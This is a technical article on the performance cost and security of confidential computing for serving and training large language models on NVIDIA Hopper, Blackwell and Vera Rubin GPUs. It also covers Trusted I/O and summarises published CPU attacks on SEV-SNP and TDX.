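Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights take up about 397 GB, more than two B200s can hold. MiniMax-M2.7's 115 GB of 4-bit weights would fit on one B200 but need two H100s with 80 GB each. Operators often use more GPUs than they need to hold a model, because each GPU then reads a smaller share of the weights at every step and the tokens arrive sooner.

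The methods differ in what data the GPUs have to send each other. Most of this data is activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next.

| Method | What each GPU holds | Traffic between GPUs during inference |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Activations of every token, combined across all GPUs in every layer |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model | Each token's activations, to the GPUs with its experts and back |
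| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model, or of its attention layers | None between copies |
| Pipeline parallelism | A group of consecutive layers | Each token's activations, once between one group and the next |

Tensor parallelism creates the most traffic. Each GPU multiplies the activations by its own slice of the weights and gets a partial result for every token. The GPUs then run an all-reduce, which adds up the partial results and gives every GPU the total. A typical model needs two all-reduces per layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward part.

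In a common version, the ring all-reduce, *N* GPUs each split their *S* bytes into *N* pieces. They pass pieces around a ring for *N* − 1 steps to add them up, then for another *N* − 1 steps to distribute the totals. Each GPU therefore sends

2 × (*N* − 1) / *N* × *S* bytes.

Suppose the 36-layer example model stores each token's activations as 4,096 two-byte numbers, or 8 KB. *S* is then about 262 KB when the model decodes one token for each of 32 requests, and 82 MB when it processes a 10,000-token prompt. Link bandwidth therefore matters most in prefill, while the delay of each small exchange matters more in decode.

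Operators can combine these methods. For example, each GPU can hold a full copy of the attention layers and handle its own requests, while the experts are spread over all the GPUs.

### Hopper: slow encrypted traffic or open links

In a typical H100 server, NVLink connects eight GPUs through four switch chips called NVSwitches. Under NVIDIA's normal threat model, these links and switches are untrusted, so a GPU has to encrypt data before sending it to another GPU.

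Gu and colleagues describe how GPUs could exchange encrypted data, with each pair sharing a key. The sender would encrypt the data and put it in a small unprotected part of GPU memory. The receiver would copy it from there and decrypt it into its own protected region. On Hopper, the copy engines would have to do the encryption, which NVIDIA says adds delay and can slow some workloads.

NVIDIA's software does not support spreading a model over several Hopper GPUs in confidential mode. Its August 2025 release allowed only one GPU per virtual machine in that mode and no direct transfers between GPUs. An earlier release let a customer assign several GPUs to one virtual machine, according to *Use CC in multi-GPU system (with NvSwitch)*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. Those GPUs worked independently, without NVLink, which is enough to run separate copies of a small model.

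Chrapek and colleagues point out that splitting one model securely across H100s requires sending the traffic between them through the host. The owner does not have to trust anything new, because the data stays encrypted outside the GPUs and the virtual machines. But this route is very slow for tensor parallelism. At the speeds measured on newer Blackwell servers, a small encrypted copy takes about 40 microseconds out of a GPU and 32 into one. The example model has 72 all-reduces per step, so these copies would add at least 5 milliseconds to every token, even with two GPUs in one virtual machine. A 10,000-token prompt would send about 5.9 GB in each direction, which takes about 1.2 seconds at 10 GB/s if the two copies do not overlap.

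#### Protected PCIe mode

NVIDIA's alternative for the H100 and H200 is protected PCIe mode. The GPUs still encrypt traffic to and from the CPU but send each other unencrypted data over NVLink. One virtual machine gets all eight GPUs and four switches, so no other customer's GPU shares the links. NVIDIA extended attestation to check the switches as well as the GPUs.

The owner has to trust that nobody with physical access taps NVLink. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user asked whether a physical attack could expose the data sent over NVLink. A respondent said it could, describing this as "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security", but added that an attacker would need a protocol analyser for NVIDIA's proprietary links, which may be hard to obtain, and would probably have to modify the circuit board. The tap might also disturb the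 signal enough for the customer to notice.

These obstacles are real but smaller than those protecting the GPU's own memory, because the wiring runs across the circuit board, outside the sealed package. During normal inference, a tap would capture activations but not the weights, because each GPU receives its share of the weights over encrypted PCIe. The mode is a greater risk to users' prompts than to the weights. Someone who had the model could probably recover prompts from the activations of its early layers.

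In Protected PCIe mode, a customer who needs two GPUs has to take all eight, and NVIDIA supports only air-cooled servers with this exact layout. Programs must use NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, and cannot share GPU memory between processes, which some inference engines do to speed up small all-reduces. NVIDIA's announcement gives no throughput figure for the mode. Since NVLink runs without encryption, the slowdown should come mainly from slower launches and copies to and from the CPU, as on a single GPU.

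### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic, so data no longer has to pass through the copy engines. Nertney and Mandakolathur described this in August 2025 for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine, but NVIDIA's release notes from that month still limited the B200 to one GPU per virtual machine. A user later confirmed in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200s worked with driver version 590. According to an earlier answer in the thread, the hardware encrypts at or near the full speed of the link.

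Asad and Grunseid measured a larger cost on four of the B200s in their test server:

| Test | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, by copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Write, by copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −11% |
| Read, by compute cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
| Write, by compute cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18% |
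| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all, used for experts | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Delay of a small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

The first four rows probably sum the traffic of all twelve sender-receiver pairs, since 9,170 GB/s is far more than one B200 can send. Dividing by twelve gives 764 GB/s per pair.

Asad and Grunseid list a 10% loss for both all-reduce and all-to-all, but the speeds they report give 16% for all-reduce and 13% for all-to-all. They attribute the lower figure to overlapping transfers, which hide part of the slowdown, but the recomputed losses do not support that explanation. NCCL normally runs all-reduces on the GPU's compute cores, so a loss close to the 18% measured for those cores is unsurprising.

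Confidential mode also blocks multicast, in which an NVSwitch copies one message to several GPUs. Software that relies on multicast has to use another method, which may be slower even without the added delay of encryption.

### Serving one large model on eight GPUs

Asad and Grunseid served MiniMax-M2.7 with tensor parallelism over eight B200s, using the patched version of SGLang with overlap scheduling and CUDA graphs on. Their main test had 32 requests in progress, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 2,048-token reply. In two sessions of five runs per mode, the median losses were 3.6% and 2.8%.

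The same test point also appears in two single-run series, with losses of 4.8% and 1.1%, so differences of a percentage point or two in these single runs mean little. In the series that varied the load, the protected server was as fast as the unprotected one with one or eight requests, but lost 3.4% with 16 and 5.4% with 64 or 128. Asad and Grunseid explain that a larger batch sends more activations per step, so the GPUs spend more of their time on encrypted traffic until computation and communication grow together.

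The protected server showed no slowdown on a single request, which is surprising because its small writes were much slower. The unprotected server took about 5.8 milliseconds per token. If a model with 60 layers had to wait for one small write in each layer, the extra delay would be about 0.65 milliseconds per token, or 11%. The protected server's all-reduce must therefore avoid most of this delay or overlap it with other work.

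#### Why short replies lose more

With 1,024-token prompts and 32 requests in progress, the loss fell from 14.4% for 256-token replies to 1.1% for 2,048-token replies. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to prefill, in which the GPUs have to exchange activations for the whole prompt before they can continue. During decode, the GPUs exchange activations for only one token per request at each step, and the delay overlaps with the time needed to read memory. A longer reply therefore spreads the prefill delay over more tokens.

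To test this, the throughput figures can be converted into time per request. A server that keeps *c* requests in progress and produces *L* tokens for each takes on average

*c* × *L* / throughput.

For the shortest replies, this gives 32 × 256 / 1,701 = 4.82 seconds without protection and 5.63 with it.

| Prompt (tokens) | Reply (tokens) | Requests at once | Throughput loss | Added time per request |
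|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 256 | 32 | 14.4% | 0.81 s |
| 1,024 | 512 | 32 | 10.1% | 0.80 s |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 32 | 7.0% | 0.97 s |
| 1,024 | 2,048 (repeated runs) | 32 | 2.8–3.6% | 0.73–0.95 s |
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 32 | 3.9% | 0.55 s |
| 32,768 | 2,048 | 16 | −0.4% | −0.1 s |

With 1,024-token prompts, confidential mode added 0.7 to 1.0 seconds at all four reply lengths. This is good evidence that the delay comes from prefill or from something else that happens once per request.

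Encrypted bandwidth is a less convincing explanation for that slowdown. A prompt four times as long requires sending about four times as much data during prefill, yet the added time was lower. With 32,768-token prompts, there was no measurable loss. Asad and Grunseid themselves point out that encrypting traffic cannot reduce throughput by a larger percentage than it reduces link speed. Their figure of 10% for the reduction in link speed could not explain a 14.4% loss of throughput. If the reduction is 16%, as recomputed, the server would have to spend about 90% of its time on all-reduces to lose that much.

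The slowdown is more likely to be a fixed delay for each prefill. An added 0.81 seconds for 32 prompts is about 25 milliseconds per prompt. With all eight GPUs assigned, a launch takes about 31 microseconds, so roughly 900 launches per prompt would be enough to cause that delay, though SGLang's graphs should have removed many of them. The loss of multicast could also contribute. A trace of the launches during prefill would help show which matters.

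Whatever the cause, operators should expect to lose about 15% of throughput on a service that classifies documents or returns short answers, and a few percent on one that writes long replies.

#### Four GPUs instead of eight

On four GPUs, median throughput in the main test fell only 1.5%, from 2,458 to 2,420 tokens per second. Asad and Grunseid attribute the smaller drop to having half as many GPUs in each all-reduce.

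In a ring, going from eight GPUs to four reduces the amount each GPU sends from 1.75*S* to 1.5*S*, or 14%. The number of steps falls from 14 to 6, and each GPU has twice as much computing to do between exchanges, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time. With 256-token replies, the four-GPU server still lost 15%, about the same as the eight-GPU one, which is more evidence that traffic does not cause most of that loss.

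The absolute speeds matter more than the difference between 1.5 and 3%. In the repeated tests in confidential mode, four GPUs were about 97% as fast as eight, so an operator with eight GPUs could run two copies of the model on four each. With 32 requests per copy, the two would together produce about 4,840 tokens per second if neither slowed the other, compared with the 3,943 that a single eight-GPU copy produced with 64 requests. Asad and Grunseid did not test two copies together, but the possible 23% gain is much larger than any slowdown from encryption here.

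#### Long prompts

In another pair of tests, Asad and Grunseid varied the prompt length with 32 requests in progress and 256-token replies. They ran MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, with each attention layer divided between two of them. They ran Qwen3.5-397B on eight GPUs, each with a full copy of the attention layers and a share of the experts. Overlap scheduling was off in both tests.

| Prompt (tokens) | MiniMax, attention divided: loss | Added time per request | Qwen, attention not divided: loss | Added time per request |
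|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.0% | 0.7 s | 11.1% | 1.2 s |
| 8,000 | 12.6% | 1.3 s | 8.3% | 1.1 s |
| 16,000 | 11.4% | 1.5 s | 2.2% | 0.5 s |
| 32,000 | 14.5% | 3.1 s | 1.9% | 0.8 s |

As prompts get longer, the percentage overhead rises if the GPUs divide the attention layers and falls if each GPU handles attention by itself. With divided layers, a longer prompt means more activations to combine, and the added time rises from 0.7 to 3.1 seconds. When each GPU handles attention by itself, there is no attention all-reduce to encrypt. The added time stays near one second while the request takes longer, so the overhead is a smaller share of the total.

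Asad and Grunseid therefore recommend expert and data parallelism over tensor parallelism for long prompts. The traffic explanation fits these results better than it fits the short replies, but the two tests used different models and numbers of GPUs. Their eight-GPU test of MiniMax also divided the attention layers and lost nothing with 32,768-token prompts. If the added time in the four-GPU test had scaled with the number of prompts, the eight-GPU server would have lost about 5%. Running one model with each kind of parallelism on the same GPUs would be a much stronger test.

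They also write that pipeline, expert and data parallelism add essentially no overhead in confidential mode. But the Qwen server, which used expert and data parallelism, lost 11.1% with 4,000-token prompts, and they report no test of pipeline parallelism.

### NVIDIA's 98% figure

NVIDIA tested the same Qwen model on a B300 server in 2026 and announced that confidential mode runs at 98% of normal performance. The article's own table shows throughput losses from 1.0 to 7.5%, all with 1,024-token replies:

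| Requests at once | Loss, 1,024-token prompts | Loss, 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Only two of the fourteen results reach 98%. The average loss is 3.9%, so 96% would be a fairer headline figure. The phrase "up to 98%" in the text is accurate but describes the best cases.

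NVIDIA does not state how many GPUs served the model or how it divided the work among them, so the table cannot show how much encrypted NVLink reduces throughput. The server without protection also ran without SGLang's symmetric memory option, which can speed up communication between GPUs. An operator who normally uses that option might lose more throughput than the table suggests if it does not work in confidential mode.

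Even so, the results broadly agree with those of Asad and Grunseid. Both teams found losses of a few percent with patched software and replies of 1,024 tokens or more, and neither found that longer prompts always increased the loss. Both have a commercial interest in reporting small losses. Independent tests of encrypted NVLink would be especially useful because these two studies are the main evidence on it.

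### Training

Training can lose more throughput, because the GPUs exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's weights, as well as activations. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode raised the time per training step by 13% for a 41-billion-parameter model (a 12% loss of throughput) and by 11% for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size (a 10% loss). With 8-bit arithmetic, the 41-billion-parameter model's step took 24% longer, a 19% loss that their summary of "10 to 13%" omits. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, reported far larger slowdowns for Hopper-class GPUs: with four GPUs, training took 8.68 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. NVIDIA had not released software for encrypted training across several GPUs, so they emulated it with their own encryption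 code. They checked that code against a real H100 in confidential mode, but with only one GPU, so the check did not test the speed of encrypted traffic between GPUs. GPT-2-XL needed 142 all-reduces per training step, each with many rounds of encryption and decryption. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger batches reduced its slowdown to 3.03 times. These figures show why Hopper's lack of link encryption hardware matters, but they do not measure any NVIDIA product and do not apply to Blackwell.

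### Beyond one server

NVLink connects the GPUs inside each of these servers, but a model or service spread over several servers also has to use the network. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between network cards and GPU memory, so data has to take the slow encrypted path from the GPU to its CPU, cross the network to the other server's CPU, and take the slow path again to that server's GPU.

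This makes it harder to run prefill and decode on separate servers. Large services sometimes separate them because prefill needs more computing power, while decode depends more on memory speed. The prefill server has to send each prompt's KV cache to the decode server. For the example model, a 10,000-token prompt produces 1.5 GB of cache. At 10 GB/s, copying the cache out of the first GPU takes 0.15 seconds and copying it into the second takes another 0.15, not counting network time. A 400-gigabit network card with direct access to the GPUs could move it in about 0.03 seconds.

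The software could hide some of the delay by sending the cache in pieces and overlapping the transfers. But the virtual machines also have to encrypt the data for the network and pass it through another staging buffer, which caused most of the network losses in tests by Misono and colleagues. Asad and Grunseid expect split prefill and decode to be difficult in confidential mode but did not measure it. Until someone measures it, running both phases on the same server is the safer choice.

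When a model is too large for one server, tensor parallelism across servers would send every all-reduce over the slow path, whereas pipeline parallelism sends each token's activations only once per server boundary. In the example model, that is 8 KB per token, so the fixed delay of each copy would matter more than the bandwidth.

NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system connects 72 GPUs in one rack through NVLink, which would let much larger models avoid the network. NVIDIA promises nearly the same speed across the rack as without encryption, but gives no measurements. For traffic that leaves the rack, Trusted I/O could remove the detour if the GPU and the network card both support it.

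## Will direct GPU access to protected memory remove the cost?

Trusted I/O lets a GPU that the guest has verified read and write a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so data no longer has to pass through the staging buffer. This should make large copies about five times as fast as they are now in confidential mode. Much of the kernel launch delay may remain, and trusted I/O does not reduce the overhead of NVLink encryption. These estimates come from measurements of the current path, because AMD and Intel have described their designs but not given test results. NVIDIA's drivers for Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers in 2026.

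### Encrypting the link in hardware

IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) is a PCIe extension that moves encryption from software into the hardware at each end of the connection. One end is the root port, where PCIe leaves the CPU, and the other is the GPU. Each end encrypts the packets it sends, so someone with a probe on the wires sees only encrypted data. It also checks the packets it receives and detects any that an attacker has altered or replayed.

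Many servers have PCIe switches between the CPU and the GPU. IDE can encrypt each hop separately or run from end to end. TDX Connect uses the end-to-end form, selective IDE, so that the guest does not have to trust the switches (Intel (2025)). Nertney and Mandakolathur warn that any switch in the path must still support forwarding the encrypted packets.

An encrypted link doesn't show that the device at the far end is a genuine GPU, or that the host has configured it safely. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), which AMD, Intel and other companies developed through the PCIe standards body, covers both.

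### How a guest accepts a device

TDISP requires one security manager in the device and another for the CPU, which is the Secure Processor on AMD and the TDX module on Intel. The two managers communicate over SPDM, the standard that NVIDIA's driver already uses for its session with the GPU. The host carries their messages but cannot read them or change them unnoticed.

Combining the descriptions from Intel and AMD (2023), a GPU joins a confidential virtual machine as follows:

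1. The host finds a device that supports TDISP and asks the CPU's security manager to connect to it. The two managers set up a secure session and use it to agree on the IDE keys.
2. The host configures the device, which includes choosing the memory addresses that lead to its registers. It then asks to assign the device to the virtual machine, and the device's manager locks the configuration.
3. The guest obtains the device's certificates, signed measurements of its firmware and settings, and a report of where its registers appear in memory.
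4. The guest checks this evidence, or has a remote verifier check it, and decides whether to accept the device into its trusted computing base.
5. If the guest accepts, the CPU's manager opens private memory to the device, and the device's manager lets it start work.

The lock in step 2 stops the host from changing the device's configuration after the guest has checked it. For example, if the host later moves the device's registers to other addresses, the device enters an error state in which it must not expose the guest's data. Without the register report, the host could also map the addresses out of order or to another device, and the guest would send its commands to the wrong place.

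The host can take the device back at any time, even if the guest has stopped responding. The device must erase the guest's data before anyone can reconfigure it.

TDISP can also assign part of a device. For example, a network card can present itself as several virtual cards, each assigned to a different virtual machine. Each virtual card goes through these steps separately.

### How SEV-TIO and TDX Connect control access

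Both designs enforce the guest's decision in the IOMMU, the unit that translates addresses for devices.

SEV-TIO adds a Secure Device Table, which only the Secure Processor can write. Each entry records which guest a device belongs to and which of the guest's four privilege levels it has. When the GPU requests an address, the IOMMU translates it and checks the reverse map table as if the guest had made the request at that level. The same check that stops the host from remapping a guest's memory therefore also stops it from pointing the GPU at another guest's page.

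The guest must also be able to revoke the GPU's access to a page. The IOMMU caches recent translations, and a hypervisor that relayed the guest's commands could drop the command to clear an old entry. AMD therefore requires the guest to use a hardware interface that sends commands directly to the IOMMU.

TDX Connect gives the IOMMU a second set of page tables for trusted devices, which the TDX module controls. Once the host enables TDX Connect for an IOMMU, only the module can write the registers that control these tables and the root port's encryption. Gu and colleagues explain that packets on the encrypted link carry a bit that marks them as trusted traffic.

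### What disappears from a copy

Under Trusted I/O, an inference server would leave its token IDs in private memory, and the driver would give the GPU their address. The memory controller would decrypt the data as the GPU read it, and the root port would encrypt it again for the link, so no program on the CPU would have to handle it.

Today, the CPU does a lot of work for each copy. When Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB from a GPU, they counted 17,505 calls to the decryption library, each handling about 517 KB. In their largest copies to the GPU, encryption used about 77% of one CPU core.

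Their measurements also allow a rough estimate of the gain. If the steps run one after another, copying *B* bytes through the staging buffer takes

*t* = *B* / *e* + *B* / *p* + *r*,

where *e* is the speed of encryption on one core, *p* is the unprotected speed of the link, and *r* is the time for the extra copy and other overhead. For 1 GB on their B200 server, the total is about 100 milliseconds. Encryption at 13.9 GB/s accounts for 72 of them and the link at 51.6 GB/s for 19, which leaves about 9 for *r*. Trusted I/O removes the encryption term and most of *r*, so the copy should take little more than 19 milliseconds. It would probably not quite reach the unprotected speed, because IDE's authentication codes use some of the link's capacity.

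PipeLLM's results support this estimate. Encrypting the data in advance made its transfers about seven times as fast, even though PipeLLM still made the extra copy that Trusted I/O would avoid.

Workloads that keep moving data would gain the most. FlexGen should recover nearly all the throughput it lost by streaming weights over the encrypted path. Restoring a KV cache from CPU memory could again be faster than recomputing it. Start-up would hardly change with vLLM's default loader, because copying is only a small part of its loading time.

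### What a model that stays in GPU memory would gain

Faster transfers would barely matter in decode, but Trusted I/O might stop copies from blocking the CPU thread. If the GPU could write tokens straight into private memory, the CPU would not have to decrypt them, and NVIDIA could make these copies asynchronous again.

Yin and Wang's test on a B300 shows how much this might be worth. Their unprotected server handled 128 requests at 4,522 tokens per second, or 28.3 milliseconds per step. Suppose Trusted I/O made overlap scheduling work normally and left only the 0.36 milliseconds per step that confidential mode added when neither server used overlap. The loss, which was 9 to 21% in their test, would then be

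1 − 28.3 / (28.3 + 0.36) ≈ 1.3%.

However, the patched version of SGLang already gets close to this on some models. An operator who runs it would gain little from Trusted I/O as long as the model stays in GPU memory.

The effect on kernel launches is harder to predict. With direct access, the GPU could read its launch commands from private memory, much as it does on an ordinary server. Most of the extra 12 microseconds per launch should disappear if they come from preparing staging buffers and converting pages, but they could remain if the GPU's firmware causes the delay. Asad and Grunseid cite an earlier H100 study that attributes the delay to the GPU System Processor's firewall and secure session rather than to bulk encryption. Either way, NVIDIA would have to change how its driver submits work.

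| Cost in confidential mode | Likely effect of Trusted I/O |
|---|---|
| Encryption in software | Disappears |
| Extra copy through the staging buffer | Disappears |
| Copies that block the CPU thread | Probably disappears, if NVIDIA changes its driver |
| About 12 µs extra per kernel launch | Unclear |
| Slower NVLink between GPUs, by 11–18% | Stays, because this traffic does not use PCIe |
| Encryption of the CPU's own memory | Stays |

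### What supports it at the end of 2026?

Trusted I/O needs support from the CPU, the hypervisor, the host and guest operating systems, and the GPU's firmware and driver. That support is further along in some of these than in others.

AMD lists Trusted I/O as a new feature of its EPYC 9005 server processors, but its *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* was still a "Technical Preview" at revision 0.91 in July 2025. Intel's position is less clear. Intel warns in its June 2025 specification that it does not guarantee the interfaces in any future product. Its support page on whether all Xeon 6 processors support TDX Connect, last reviewed in February 2026, lists the processor families that support TDX but does not answer the question, so a buyer would need to ask about the exact model.

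Linux first supported PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026, according to Gu and colleagues. On AMD, Kardashevskiy's *crypto/ccp* patch, posted in November 2025, lets the host set up the secure session and the encrypted link. The kernel now includes this patch, labelled "phase 1". Kardashevskiy has proposed a separate patch for the guest, which would lock the device, read its report and accept the device. Without these guest steps, the GPU cannot access private memory, even over an encrypted link.

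Intel's code came later. In March, Xu posted *PCI/TSM* (2026), a set of 31 patches for TDX Connect. Xu was aiming for Linux 7.1 but called that target "quite aggressive". The patches set up only link encryption, which has to work before a guest can accept a device, and do not change the KVM hypervisor. One piece they depend on, from Gao's *coco/tdx-host* (2026), entered the kernel's TDX development branch only on 3 June, so the full set probably missed version 7.1.

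NVIDIA's software is the larger obstacle. Its August 2025 release notes describe the single-GPU modes for Hopper, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 as using a staging buffer ("a Bounce Buffer"), and Gu and colleagues found the same limit for Hopper and Blackwell in the notes for driver 590. Asad and Grunseid's tests with driver 595.71.05 also used staging buffers. NVIDIA says a later release, 595.91.07, corrects the unreliable CUDA timing function by adding a wait "specifically for bounce-buffer CC modes". That wording is consistent with a mode that doesn't use staging buffers, but does not show that one exists.

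Anyone renting a Hopper or Blackwell GPU should therefore expect staging buffers unless NVIDIA's notes for that exact driver and firmware list direct access. A customer can also check by timing a large copy from a single program after attestation confirms that confidential mode is on. On a recent server, a speed of about 10 GB/s suggests a staging buffer, while about 50 GB/s would be strong evidence of direct access.

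### Vera Rubin

NVIDIA's next generation could avoid PCIe between the CPU and GPU. The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack pairs its 72 GPUs with 36 of NVIDIA's Vera CPUs, and NVIDIA says its third-generation confidential computing covers the whole rack. Vera has Arm-compatible cores, so it uses neither TDX nor SEV-SNP. It has its own confidential computing features and a 1.8 TB/s NVLink connection to the GPUs, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server*. Even if that figure is the total for both directions, the link is about 17 times as fast as the unprotected PCIe copies on Asad and Grunseid's B200 server.

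The link also supports coherent memory, which lets the CPU and GPU use each other's memory without explicit copies. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the rack encrypts data between its CPUs and GPUs. This hardware could make staging buffers unnecessary, but the GPU may still be unable to read a virtual machine's private memory, even over a fast encrypted link. NVIDIA's promised speed for the rack also needs independent testing, especially for KV cache offloading. NVIDIA is promoting a companion storage rack that holds the cache outside the GPUs, and says it can raise throughput by up to five times. That gain would depend on transfers staying fast in confidential mode.

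The customer would have to trust NVIDIA for the CPU, the GPUs and the links between them. With an x86 server, the customer has to trust two companies, which is not clearly safer because a serious flaw in either company's components can expose the data.

### The price in security

Trusted I/O closes some gaps in the current design. Gu and colleagues point out that with staging buffers, developers must choose which data to encrypt and may miss some. In NVIDIA's driver, for example, the host can read the number of pieces in a management message and can often infer the message's type from it. If such messages moved to private memory, the host could no longer read that number.

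Direct access also lets a faulty GPU do more harm. With staging buffers, malicious GPU firmware could leak the weights and prompts on the GPU but could not access the virtual machine's private memory. With direct access, it might also read the server's TLS key and disk encryption key, or change the inference server's code.

Under SEV-TIO, the guest sets the device's privilege level and supplies its page tables, so it can limit the damage by exposing only the buffers that the GPU needs. But the guest would then have to update those tables whenever the buffers changed, which takes time. A driver that opened all of private memory would be simpler and perhaps faster, but much riskier.

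The guest also relies on the GPU to enforce its own lock, because the device's security manager runs on the GPU itself. An attacker who extracted a GPU's identity key could build a fake card that passed the check. Such a card can already collect any weights and prompts that a deceived guest sends it. With Trusted I/O, it could also read and change any private memory the guest had opened. If the virtual machine runs only one model, the main additional loss would be the machine's keys. If it also handles other services, the loss could include their data.

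## How could an operator still get at the weights or the data?

An operator can still get at protected weights or prompts by exploiting a flaw in the CPU's protection, tapping the server's memory, or breaking into the software inside the virtual machine. The most damaging published attacks go through the CPU. Gu and colleagues point out that breaking the CPU's protection also defeats the GPU's, because the confidential virtual machine holds the code and data before they reach the GPU and has full control over the GPU's configuration. An attacker who controls the virtual machine therefore doesn't need to break the GPU's firewall or the encrypted link.

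### Software attacks on SEV-SNP

These attacks require control of the hypervisor and, in some cases, of the server's boot firmware. A malicious operator has both.

Several of these attacks target the reverse map table, the record of who owns each page of memory. The Secure Processor sets up this table before any confidential virtual machine can run. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reports that RMPocalypse (2025) exploited a gap in how the Secure Processor and the main processor coordinate during that setup, which let the host control the table's initial contents. *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, from the server maker Thomas-Krenn, lists the firmware versions that fix the flaw.

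*FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, demonstrates another way to corrupt the same table. Boot firmware configures part of the internal network that carries memory requests across an AMD chip. Malicious boot firmware could misdirect the Secure Processor's writes, so the table never received its protective entries. The host could then read and change a guest's memory, forge its attestation report and switch it into debug mode. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, released in November and December 2025. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* says Google has applied the fix.

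*BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde at the same university, describes a second attack on the internal network. The attack made the Secure Processor, which has the highest privilege on the chip, overwrite settings on the hypervisor's behalf. This turned off SEV-SNP's checks in the IOMMU, so devices under the host's control could read and write private memory. The attack worked on AMD's two latest processor designs, Zen 4 and Zen 5, and took at most 25 milliseconds. AMD acknowledged the findings and assigned two vulnerability numbers. SEV-TIO depends on the same IOMMU checks, so a similar flaw would undermine it too.

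Other attacks interfere with a program while it runs. CacheWarp (2024) abused an instruction that discards changes still waiting in the processor's cache, so the guest continued with old values. AMD lists its first three EPYC generations as affected. StackWarp (2026) corrupted the stack pointer, which marks where a program's current working data is. EntrySign (2025) exploited weak cryptography in the microcode update mechanism to let the host load its own microcode, the processor's built-in low-level instructions. Shen and Qin report that AMD issued firmware or microcode updates for all three.

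Official severity ratings can understate such flaws. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw behind StackWarp at 3.2 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 4.6 on a newer one. Attacks that need administrator privileges score lower on the scale, but an untrusted operator already has those privileges.

Heracles (2025) and related attacks exploit SEV-SNP's deterministic encryption by watching for repeated values in encrypted memory. Heracles is a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker gets the machine to encrypt known data and compares the results with the victim's encrypted data. CipherSteal (2025) used this kind of leak to steal neural network inputs. AMD's Zen 5 server processors offer ciphertext hiding, which stops the host's software from reading a guest's encrypted memory.

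Side channels can also reveal how a guest uses memory. AMD's *Prefetcher Side Channel Attack* describes GhostFetch, which exploits the prefetcher, the hardware that predicts what data a program will need next. The attack can expose a secret only if the secret affects which code a program runs or which memory it accesses. Well-written encryption code avoids this, but a tokenizer looks up pieces of the prompt in a table, so prompts could in principle leak. AMD replied that the researchers had found no prefetcher that it had not already disclosed.

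A host can also exploit the inputs that a guest's operating system accepts from it. Heckler and WeSee (both 2024) injected false interrupts, which are signals that tell an operating system to stop and handle an event. In 2025, Takekoshi and colleagues exploited the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. The host supplies these tables, which can contain code that the guest's kernel runs, and the launch measurement does not cover them. A guest can therefore pass attestation and still run the host's code. Shen and Qin suggest using SEV-SNP's privilege levels to shield the guest from such inputs.

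### Software attacks on Intel TDX

Intel puts much of its protection in the TDX module, so one bug there can expose every confidential virtual machine on a server. SecurityWeek reports that a joint review by Google and Intel found five vulnerabilities and 35 other bugs and weaknesses. The worst vulnerability involved live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server. The module checked the machine's settings before using them, and the host could change them in between to make the machine debuggable. Intel patched all five vulnerabilities and rated its February 2026 advisory "high".

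In another joint review, this time with Microsoft, Intel describes three vulnerabilities that allowed an attacker to forge a guest's attestation data or take over the TDX module completely.

TDXdown (2024) and TDXploit (2025) are single-stepping attacks, in which the host interrupts a guest after every instruction or so and observes what has changed. TELESCOPE (2026) leaked data through the performance counters of a neighbouring processor core. These methods are best suited to small secrets such as encryption keys. Copying a hundred gigabytes of weights this way would be impractical, but an operator who stole the disk key could use it to decrypt the weights.

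Researchers have published more serious attacks on SEV-SNP than on TDX, but this is weak evidence that TDX is safer. Schlüter and colleagues planned to study Intel's internal network too, but gave up because its checks are proprietary and undocumented. They could analyse AMD's because AMD publishes more documentation and source code.

### Why a report has to show the patch level

The operator decides whether to install a firmware fix, and a malicious operator can also reinstall old firmware. The customer therefore needs a report of which version is running, and old firmware must not be able to forge it.

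AMD ties the signing key to the firmware version. Each chip contains a secret root seed. In simplified form, the chip starts with *s*<sub>255</sub>, the root seed, and computes

*s*<sub>*v*−1</sub> = *H*(*s<sub>v</sub>*),

where *H* is a hash function that nobody can feasibly reverse. Firmware with security version *v* receives *s<sub>v</sub>* and derives its signing key from it. Version 5 can compute the secret for version 4, but version 4 cannot compute the one for version 5. An attacker who takes over old firmware can therefore sign only reports that admit to an old version. The real scheme has a separate chain for each of three parts: the Secure Processor's bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode.

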